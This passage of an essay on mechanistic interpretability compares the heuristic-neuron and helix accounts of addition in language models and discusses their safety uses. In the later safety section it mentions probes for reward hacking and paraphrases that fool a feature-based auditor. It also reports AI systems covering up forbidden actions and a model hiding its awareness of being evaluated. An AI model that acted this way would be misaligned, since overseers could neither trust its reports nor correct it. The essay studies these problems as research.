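Geiger, Harding and Icard favour this reply. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If we explain this ability by a general procedure for comparing pairs, we should expect the child to do the same with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was too general.

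However, parasite features can pass an ordinary test on new cases. In one experiment, *Parasite Features* linked a sentence's topic (entertainment or food) to Llama's judgment of whether the sentence was positive or negative. The link also worked on words the researchers had kept out of training, where it made the intended judgment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. A better test uses cases for which a false description would predict something different. Feucht and colleagues did this when they copied a sum from a question about months into an addition prompt.

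We could also require that the map itself do no computing. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example where this matters. One part of a circuit records whether the first of two pairs matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part records whether the second pair matches, but a reversible map can compute this by comparing the two parts. The circuit then appears to check each pair separately and compare the results, even though the map computed whether the second pair matches.

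A sharp line is hard to draw here, because even a rotation does some arithmetic on the activations. But researchers can measure the problem by fitting the same kind of map to a network that can't do the task. If the map succeeds there, its success on the real network is much less impressive. Sutter and colleagues note that even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have partly learned the task.

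Pragmatists may reply that none of this matters if a description lets us predict and control the network, but they still have to say which predictions they care about. Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatist view seriously, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. The carry in Llama is a good tool for someone who only wants to lower the model's answers by 10, but anyone who expected the model to stop carrying after losing those two dimensions would be wrong. Two descriptions that disagree about the predictions a pragmatist cares about can't both be acceptable.

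### How much freedom the two accounts had

Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark trained an alignment map to produce the outputs they wanted, so the problems with such maps don't carry over directly. But both groups had other choices to make:

| | Bag of heuristics | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the researchers chose | Types of rule, and a 60% threshold for a match | Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
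| Room to fit the data | Several labels per neuron, with 249 possible remainder rules alone | Nine directions for all the numbers, and 27 constants per neuron |
| Strongest control | Knocking out equally many important neurons whose rules did not match the sum | Fitting the helix to shuffled numbers, and testing it on numbers left out of the fit |

Nikankin and colleagues used the network's neurons as they were, so they had little freedom in where to look, but they could choose how to label each neuron. A label can fit a neuron by accident, much as several logic gates could fit one neuron in the XOR network. The knockouts limit this problem, but they don't show that each label is the best one available. A neuron labelled "remainder 2 when divided by 5" might actually respond to a smooth wave, and knocking it out would have much the same effect. The labels also held up only moderately well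 when Naganna and colleagues changed the format of the problem.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used a less flexible fit. Nine directions are too few to give 100 numbers arbitrary positions, as the test with shuffled numbers confirmed. They also fitted the helix to GPT-J's number vectors without using the model's answers, so the fit could not select directions for their effect on the output. The helix for a single number is therefore unlikely to be a parasite feature.

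The evidence for the helix has a different weakness, which is that a replacement vector close enough to the original will lead the network to the same answer whatever later layers read from it. The comparison with PCA helps, because the helix preserved more of the effect on addition than the directions along which the vectors vary most. The test of the helix for a + b provides even less evidence about the algorithm, since it could succeed however GPT-J calculated the sum.

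Feucht and colleagues trained their subspace for the sum in Llama 3.1 8B on the model's outputs, so it is exposed to the problem with parasite features. Its IIA of 96.6% is no higher than the scores for the absurd carries in the same model. Other evidence sets it apart from them. Most importantly, switching off the 28 neurons that write to this subspace badly damaged addition, whereas removing the supposed carry hardly affected it.

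Another difficulty is that the two accounts rest mainly on different networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks solve a task by the same method, even when the method is unknown. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably share a method.

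To test this, they built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted. The similarity between sorting and counting networks averaged only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the task with two names, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 when compared with each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

The same comparison between GPT-J and Llama would help show whether findings about addition in one apply to the other. It would not settle which description is right, and it could miss a shared method if the two networks' internal states are not linearly related.

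The absurd carries suggest a further control for both accounts. Researchers could repeat each group's procedure with a description that nobody believes, such as remainder rules for randomly renumbered operands or circles with periods of 7 and 13. They could also test the original rules and circles on an untrained copy of Pythia. If these controls scored nearly as well, the original scores would be weak evidence of how the models add.

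## What would make one description more correct

Controls such as circles with periods of 7 and 13 can show that a description would fit almost any network. If the neuron rules and the circles both pass these controls, one could still be better by four criteria. A better description correctly predicts the effects of interventions not used to build it. It also predicts the network's answers to new inputs, including the wrong ones. It is shorter than an equally accurate rival, and its units are ones the network keeps separate. The two kinds of prediction matter most, because a failed prediction is evidence against a description, whereas a long description can still be true.

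### Predicting new interventions

Specific predictions deserve more credit than vague ones. A prediction that accuracy will fall after a knockout could come true for many reasons, but a prediction that the network will answer 27 is much less likely to come true by luck, because two whole numbers below 100 have 199 possible sums.

By this standard, the rule labels have passed a fairly easy test. They indicate which sums the model will do worse on when certain neurons are turned off, but Nikankin and colleagues did not use them to predict the wrong answers the model would give. The circles have passed a harder test in Llama 3.1 8B. When Feucht and colleagues moved the positions on the circles to those of another sum, the answers shifted as intended, but only if the researchers also greatly enlarged the circles.

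McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made a similarly specific prediction about language. They approximated a network's internal vector for a sentence with a formula that combines a vector for each word with a vector for its position. For "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the formula and inserted the resulting vector into the network. The network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A similar edit that swapped the numbers in 18 + 4 would be a poor test, because 4 + 18 has the same answer. In 18 − 4, the swap should change the answer from 14 to −14.

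### Predicting new inputs and errors

If a network always adds correctly, every correct method of addition predicts its answers equally well. Errors and unfamiliar inputs are therefore more informative. GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly 10 suggest that it uses a periodic signal, while an analysis of failures in the heuristic neurons explained little.

OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, shows how far a description can apply beyond the inputs used to find it. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random games, with no board in its input.

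*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can determine from OthelloGPT's internal state, with 99% accuracy, whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Part of this is easy because many discs keep their original colour, but the classifier also closes 92% of the gap between perfect accuracy and a baseline that assumes discs never change colour.

The same network contains many neurons that resemble heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier researchers found. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule doesn't check whether the move trapped any discs, so other parts of the network must sometimes correct it.

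Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation. When they replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well.

They also tested whether the rules predict specific failures. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs, for example, or because of a row. For each of 48 squares, the researchers switched off the neurons for one such pattern. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The researchers take the incomplete effect as a sign that other mechanisms are also involved.

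So OthelloGPT has both a readable board and rule-like neurons, and finding one doesn't rule out the other. Singh and colleagues review earlier work which found that the network updates the board and then uses it to choose legal moves, and that editing the board changes the moves it chooses. The board is therefore an intermediate value, much like a sum's position on the circles in Llama.

Neither description predicts where OthelloGPT will fail. A program with an accurate board and the correct rules would never choose an illegal move. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the network's choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions, but in only 98.67% of positions after a player had to pass. The list of moves does not mark passes, and the network records discs relative to the current player, so losing track of whose turn it is would be a natural cause of errors. A description that covers how the network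 keeps track of turns might predict them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also found that the probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game, to 7.1% at move 58.

How widely a description holds can also depend on the training data. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games could treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. When even a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Someone who studied it only on ordinary championship games might have concluded that it understood the board in general.

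Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested reach by teaching networks new tasks. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample, and looked at how it labelled other games. They then repeated the experiment with new random labels. If the network generalises by the board, it should give two games the same label when they lead to the same board, and across the repeats it should often give them different labels when they lead to different boards.

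On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore made the network worse at telling boards apart, probably because it grouped boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the board it wrote still had the right set of legal moves.

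In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. After it was trained further to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. Newton's law correctly describes the planets, but it poorly describes how this network generalises. Likewise, the fact that rotation is a correct way to add is not, by itself, evidence that GPT-J uses it.

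These tests don't show how a network solves its original task. Further training changes the network, and even one that holds an accurate board might learn the new labels from some easier feature. Vafa and colleagues also trained their own networks, so the scores may not apply to the OthelloGPT that others have analyzed. A similar test for addition could train a network on arbitrary labels for the last digits of sums, then measure whether it extends them to new pairs of numbers. Success would suggest that the network can reuse the last digit, but that digit could come from either neurons or circles.

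### Economy for the accuracy achieved

A simple count strongly favors the helix, but it leaves out most of what the helix description requires. The helix describes each number below 100 with nine quantities, while the bag of heuristics for addition in Llama 3 8B lists 3,200 neurons, some with several labels.

Each of the nine quantities needs a direction in GPT-J's residual stream, which takes 4,096 numbers to specify, so the alignment map contains 36,864 numbers. Listing the vectors for all 100 numbers would take 409,600, about 11 times as many. But the helix describes only how the network represents numbers. To describe what the MLP layers do, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted 27 constants to each of 4,587 neurons, a total of 123,849, and these fits still missed about a quarter of the neurons' contribution.

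The alignment map for the neuron rules takes much less information to specify. "Layer 31, neuron 9208" is enough to identify a neuron, because the network already contains its weights. However, a list of neurons doesn't describe how they affect one another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the connections between neurons for a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's performance.

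The formula that McCoy and colleagues use shows how a short equation can hide a long description. It approximates a network's internal vector by

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where f is the vector for an item, r is the vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. For 18 + 4, the items would be 18 and 4, and the positions "first number" and "second number". The equation fits on one line, but the researchers have to fit every f and r, the matrix W and the vector b. There is a real saving, since 100 numbers in two positions need 102 vectors instead of 200. The formula also worked for combinations left out of the fit, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, which is better evidence of economy than the length of the equation.

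A fair count also has to include the leftover error:

total length = description + alignment map + corrections.

Suppose we want to reproduce a network's answers to 10,000 sums from a description and a list of corrections. Each correction takes about 13.3 bits to identify the sum and 7.6 bits to give the network's answer. If one description is wrong on 10% of the sums and another on 1%, their corrections take about 20,900 and 2,100 bits. The less accurate description then gives a smaller total only if it is more than about 18,800 bits shorter, which is roughly 1,200 constants of 16 bits each.

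If we count only the answers a description predicts, though, "the network adds the two numbers" is more economical than both accounts but doesn't explain how the network adds them. We should therefore also count the internal states and the results of interventions that a description predicts. No one has done this for the two accounts of addition, so it is unclear which is more economical.

### Units that the network keeps separate

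Neuroscientists often use double dissociation to look for separate units. Damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied this test to small recurrent networks, which update their internal state step by step. Each network had 256 neurons and had learned eleven tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

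The researchers looked for a part of the network that served each of these two tasks, removed one part at a time and measured accuracy on both. Their index is

smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop,

or 0 if the result is negative. If the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended ones are 10 and 5, the index is 0.40. They compared networks with two activation functions, softplus, which is always positive, and tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1:

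| Parts removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the two tasks had fairly separate subspaces but no separate neurons. The flexible maps might have created this separation, much as a map can create a parasite feature. To check, Saha and colleagues used networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Learned maps scored 0.261 on average, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also correctly found almost no separation between tasks that share a computation. The evidence is weaker for language models, where the researchers tested only whether sentences close together in a subspace had similar grammar or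 meaning, and did not remove the subspaces.

Arora and colleagues give a reason to prefer neurons. In their grammar task, Llama has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the rest with averages preserved this preference almost completely, while replacing those 200 with averages almost removed it. Sparse autoencoder features did no better for the same number of units. A circuit made of individual coordinates of the MLP output had to be about 100 times larger.

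They also studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all sums of two numbers below 100. For each last digit, they found a neuron whose contribution distinguished sums ending in that digit. When a random sum ending in 2 was compared with a random sum ending in another digit, one neuron in layer 28 contributed more to the sum ending in 2 99.8% of the time. As a control, they searched for neurons that track the sum's remainder when divided by 3, 7 or 9, and these comparisons stayed close to chance, between 40% and 60%. The last-digit labels are therefore not just a result of trying many rules. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may instead track the sum's approximate size.

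The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons are enough for one task, while Saha and colleagues asked whether two tasks use separate parts of the network. The same 200 neurons could be enough for two tasks, so both circuits could be small without being separate. Arora and colleagues also didn't compare neurons with subspaces trained for the task.

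The activation function may explain part of the difference. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that neurons tend to represent separate quantities when activity is penalised and cannot be negative. Suppose two neurons encode two independent quantities, x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the sum of the squared activations. If each neuron encodes one quantity, the penalty averages 0.67. If we rotate this code by 45 degrees, one activation becomes (y − x)/√2, which can fall to −0.71. Adding 0.71 keeps it from going negative but raises the average penalty to 1.17. If negative values were allowed, both codes would have an average penalty of 0.67, so the penalty would not favour separate neurons.

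This fits the difference between softplus and tanh. It applies less clearly to Llama, whose neurons can have negative activations. Whittington and Dorrell also warn against looking only at the shape of a population's activity. Grid cells and place cells, two kinds of neuron that help animals navigate, can look very similar in a low-dimensional plot, even though an individual grid cell responds quite differently from an individual place cell.

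In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, neurons and subspaces partly coincide. The 28 addition neurons form a separate group for each period, but on bare sums they do not separate the two operands. Switching off each group in turn could confirm the separation by period if it disturbed only that group's circle, a result known as a double dissociation.

### An experiment on one network

These 28 neurons also make Llama 3.1 8B the best place to compare the two accounts directly. Researchers could force the neurons into combinations of activations that no sum produces, and compare the model's answers with predictions from three descriptions:

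- **Rule labels** record which neurons are on. Each active neuron supports the numbers that satisfy its rule.
- **Full neuron functions** record every activation and multiply it by the neuron's output vector.
- **Circle positions** record where the combined output lies on each circle, including its distance from the centre.

Each description needs a simple formula that turns what it records into scores for the possible answers. The researchers would fit all three formulas on the same 5,000 ordinary sums, then freeze the formulas and publish their predictions before any intervention. They shouldn't use the model's later layers to make the predictions. If they did, the full neuron functions would be right by definition, because the model itself adds up the neurons' outputs.

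The researchers would hold the rest of layer 18 at its average activations to limit other routes to the answer. They would first copy all 28 activations from "6 + 8 =" into "18 + 4 =". If the answer rarely changes from 22 to 14, these neurons have too little control over the output for the experiment to work. This could well happen, given how much Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles.

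One set of tests would change the neurons' activations without moving any position on the circles. The circles with periods 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 have two coordinates each, and the circle with period 2 needs only one, for a total of 11. With 28 activations, there are at least 17 independent ways to make changes that keep these coordinates fixed. For 18 + 4, researchers would choose changes for which the rule labels predict a different answer, while the circle description predicts that the answer stays 22.

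Another set would keep the same neurons on but change how active they are, moving the circles to the marks for a different number, such as 24. The labels would still predict 22, while the circles would predict 24. The full functions can differ from the labels, as in the five-neuron example.

The researchers should keep each activation within the range it has on real sums, since extreme values might break the model. They should also make equally large changes to random neurons in the same layer to estimate how much damage any disturbance of that size would do. About 4,600 tests would again be enough for a precise comparison. The researchers should record how far off each wrong prediction is.

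If the answers follow the circles in both sets, the rule labels leave out something that later layers use. If the answers change while the circles stay fixed, the circle description is incomplete, and the full functions may show which other part of the neurons' output matters. If all three descriptions fail even though the first check succeeded, later layers respond to unnatural states in a way that none of the descriptions captures.

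## Which description is more useful for safety

Even if the experiment on Llama's 28 neurons favoured one description, the other could still be more useful for a particular safety problem. A false description can be useful. For example, a researcher can use the supposed carry in Llama 3.1 8B to lower the model's answers by 10, although the model hardly depends on it. The complete list of GPT-J's weights is perfectly accurate, but nobody can tell from reading it when the model will make a mistake. Which description is more useful depends on whether the goal is to predict what a model will do on unusual inputs, monitor a quantity inside it, edit its behaviour, or give assurance that it will not fail in a certain way.

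### Predicting behaviour on unusual inputs

An algorithm lets people predict how a network will behave on inputs that nobody has tested. Someone who knows that a small network adds by the Pizza method on a single circle can predict that it will fail on numbers opposite each other on that circle. A list of neuron rules doesn't allow such predictions unless it also explains how the rules combine. The risk with an algorithm is assuming that it applies to inputs the network handles differently. In principle, rotation works as well for 140 + 150 as for 14 + 15, but GPT-J represents numbers above 100 differently, so the description may not apply there.

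Looking at individual components is a better way to find odd triggers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers checked what else the counting heads attend to and found that "@@" disrupts line counting. But neuron labels are based on prompts that researchers already have, so a neuron labelled "sum between 150 and 180" might also respond to something unrelated in legal text, and the label would not show it.

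Researchers usually score both kinds of description on ordinary inputs, and a good average can hide rare exceptions. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million, a description that omits the trigger is right on 99.9999% of prompts, and a few thousand random tests would almost certainly miss the mistake.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) raised a similar worry about sparse autoencoders. One that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might increase the model's average prediction error by only a small fraction of a unit. More recently, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised this error by just 2.9% in one type of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters responded that one original reason for studying these mechanisms was unexpected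 behaviour in new situations, which is where the discarded activations might matter.

Modular addition gives an example of a small detail that matters on a minority of inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that uses the Pizza method. A single wave explained more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs, but most neurons also responded weakly to a second wave with twice the frequency. The second wave supports the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, so a description that omitted it would predict failures that the network avoids. In another network, an omitted detail could instead cause failures.

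### Monitoring an internal quantity

To build a monitor, you have to know what to read and where. The circles show both for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the sum is available just after the MLP in layer 18. A monitor there could detect the 14 that the model computes for "six months after August", even though the model outputs only "February". A monitor that read the model's ring of months would look just as convincing, but the model does not use the ring for this calculation.

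A neuron is easier to monitor because its activation is already a single number. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an alarm based on one neuron could go off for the wrong reason. It could also fail to go off when other neurons perform the same function.

Some safety monitors work without an account of the algorithm. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). The company built probes that detect the signal in real time. A signal that doesn't cause the cheating can still be useful, but there is less reason to expect it to persist after further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

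Another problem is that a small change in wording can change which features are most active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and similar tools on five families of language models. In one example, the most active features for a sentence indicate that someone is cultivating a pathogen, so an auditor would block the request. After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would allow it. The tools may not be the only cause of such changes, since the underlying model's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

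### Editing a behaviour

The circles let a researcher specify an edit directly, such as changing a sum from 7 to 6, and the same edit can work for months, hours and plain numbers. But trying to correct only the model's answers about months might damage its other arithmetic, because the same neurons do both.

Editing neurons allows smaller changes. Naganna and colleagues corrected failed sums by copying in the activations of a few neurons, without needing to know how those neurons add. But they needed a successful run to copy from. Rule labels alone are a poor guide to what an edit will do, as the invented five-neuron layer showed.

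Researchers at OpenAI therefore looked for features first and tested their effects separately. They took 35 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, that a misaligned model had given to the same prompts. They selected the 100 features whose contributions differed most between the two kinds of answer, then measured whether each feature causes misaligned behaviour. Many of the top features were associated with words such as "outrage" or "fraudulent", but that association doesn't show that they cause misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents preliminary work suggesting that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it can steer behaviour. If this holds up, choosing which features to edit will require knowing how later layers use them as well as when they are active.

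### Giving assurance that a failure will not occur

Failing to find a problem in a network is weak evidence that it has none. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

Even a complete list of neuron rules offers limited assurance, because rules that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Other AI systems could automatically label all 458,752 MLP neurons in GPT-J, but checking for interactions would mean examining about 105 billion pairs of neurons, as well as larger groups.

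An algorithm reduces the work of checking a network by treating many inputs as one case. This gives assurance only if someone can prove that the network follows the algorithm closely enough.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) produced proofs of performance for small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as converting an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The better the explanation, the less the program has to compute and the higher the minimum can be.

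Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. On average, they are right 99.92% of the time. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to into the output.

The obvious way to prove how accurate the network is would be to run it on all 16.8 million lists and count the right answers. Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. Attention forms a weighted average, so in the list 10, 25, 60, 40, the numbers 10 and 25 together can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would if it filled both places. If the network gives the right answer for lists such as 10, 10, 60, 40 and 25, 25, 60, 40, in every relevant order, it must also do so for the original list. The proof therefore only has to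 check lists with at most three different numbers.

Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They group numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the whole group. Another simplification concerns the direct path, by which the last number affects the output without going through attention. These are the average results for some of the proofs:

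| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Same, but with a cruder limit on the error from simplifying that path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

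The last row shows how unexplained error weakens a proof. The direct path contributes almost nothing in the real networks, but a proof must allow for the worst possible effect of anything it leaves unexplained, whereas an ordinary ablation replaces it with zero or an average. If 100 parts each have an independent error of 0.01 in either direction, the total error is typically about 0.1, but without further information the worst-case bound is 1.

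These errors also compound when a network multiplies matrices. Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the matrix that determines attention as a whole. When they approximated its factors separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up.

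A model with guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 lists, and the guarantee doesn't identify which ones. The method can use measures other than accuracy, but only if someone can define them formally. For example, proving that a model never deceives its users would first require a precise definition of deception.

Later work applied the method to addition. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, produced compact proofs for a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons in their Pizza network jointly double an angle. As in He and colleagues' networks, each neuron's output has almost exactly twice the phase φ of its input wave. One can picture its contribution as a rectangle under a curve, with the rectangles together approximating the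 area

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where the integral covers one full turn, k sets the frequency and c is a possible answer. The right side is highest when c is the correct sum.

This picture shortens the proof because the part of the curve that matters never has a slope of more than 2. That limits how far the area under the curve can differ from the total area of the rectangles, whatever a, b and c are, so nobody has to run the network on every sum. The proved limits on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The limits were much higher than the actual errors partly because the researchers could not efficiently account for rectangles that are too large in one place and too small in another. The limits cover only one calculation inside the network and don't guarantee that the network's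 answers are right.

I think the best argument for using both descriptions is that the proof needs the formula for each neuron, but is short only because the neurons jointly approximate a known curve.

Other researchers have proved more limited claims about larger or more varied networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents circuits in vision models whose outputs provably stay close to the full model's for every input in a small region. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could fail after even infinitesimal changes to the input. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far an interpretable replacement for a single language-model layer can depart from the original. Extra training reduced the proved limit for one GPT-2 layer by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to remain in the top 20 after a change of wording.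 They warn that an accurate replacement may have no feature for an unsafe behaviour.

### Should alignment research start from heuristics?

Some people in AI safety extend the bag of heuristics far beyond arithmetic. They suggest that whole networks consist of simple functions learned from data, some of which use the outputs of others. If models become more capable by learning more heuristics and combining them better, researchers should study which ones a model learns first and how training combines them. This might help predict whether a model's good behaviour will extend to new situations as readily as its abilities do. The view might also explain why training on human feedback needs relatively little data, since such training could mostly change how existing heuristics combine. In that case, unwanted heuristics might survive it.

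The main objection to the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis is that almost any computation fits it if the bag can be large enough. A processor is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is simple. The hypothesis only makes predictions if it sets limits, for example on how many other heuristics each one can depend on. Simple rules are also easier to find than complicated structures, so the published evidence probably overstates how common simple rules are. And since heuristics can combine into any behaviour, including planning towards a goal, the hypothesis doesn't rule out the dangers that alignment researchers worry about most.

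In one experiment discussed in this debate, GPT-4 decoded text whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet. It did unusually well on shifts of 13, which are common online, as expected if it had learned special cases. But it also did better on small shifts than on most larger ones, which suggests a general procedure that becomes less reliable with each step. A defender of heuristics can plausibly reply that the model has a rule for moving one letter forward and a limited ability to repeat it, though a repeatable rule is already much of an algorithm.

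It is worth studying how training selects and combines simple parts, even if networks are not "mostly heuristics". He et al. did this for modular addition, where training combined the parts into a general method.

Evidence about how models add two numbers does not settle how they represent goals or deception. A model could use a clean algorithm, such as rotation, for addition and loosely connected rules for deception, or the reverse. Addition is also easier to test, because researchers can change one number and calculate what the new answer should be. An intention has no comparably clear value to insert, and a goal might affect many actions over a long task.

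### What Anthropic now prioritises

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to learn what a model was "thinking" at the time, and they can't wait for a full account of its mechanisms.

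Such an account has been hard to obtain, but translating activations into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools that do this, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these translation tools. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model represented its situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but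 does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

Lindsey's update is compatible with both kinds of description, since the team also plans to study model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Detailed mechanistic accounts could help test the faster tools. For "six months after August", a translation of Llama's state after layer 18 should mention 14. If a researcher then changes the positions on the circles to those for 13, and the model's answer changes to January, the translation should change too.
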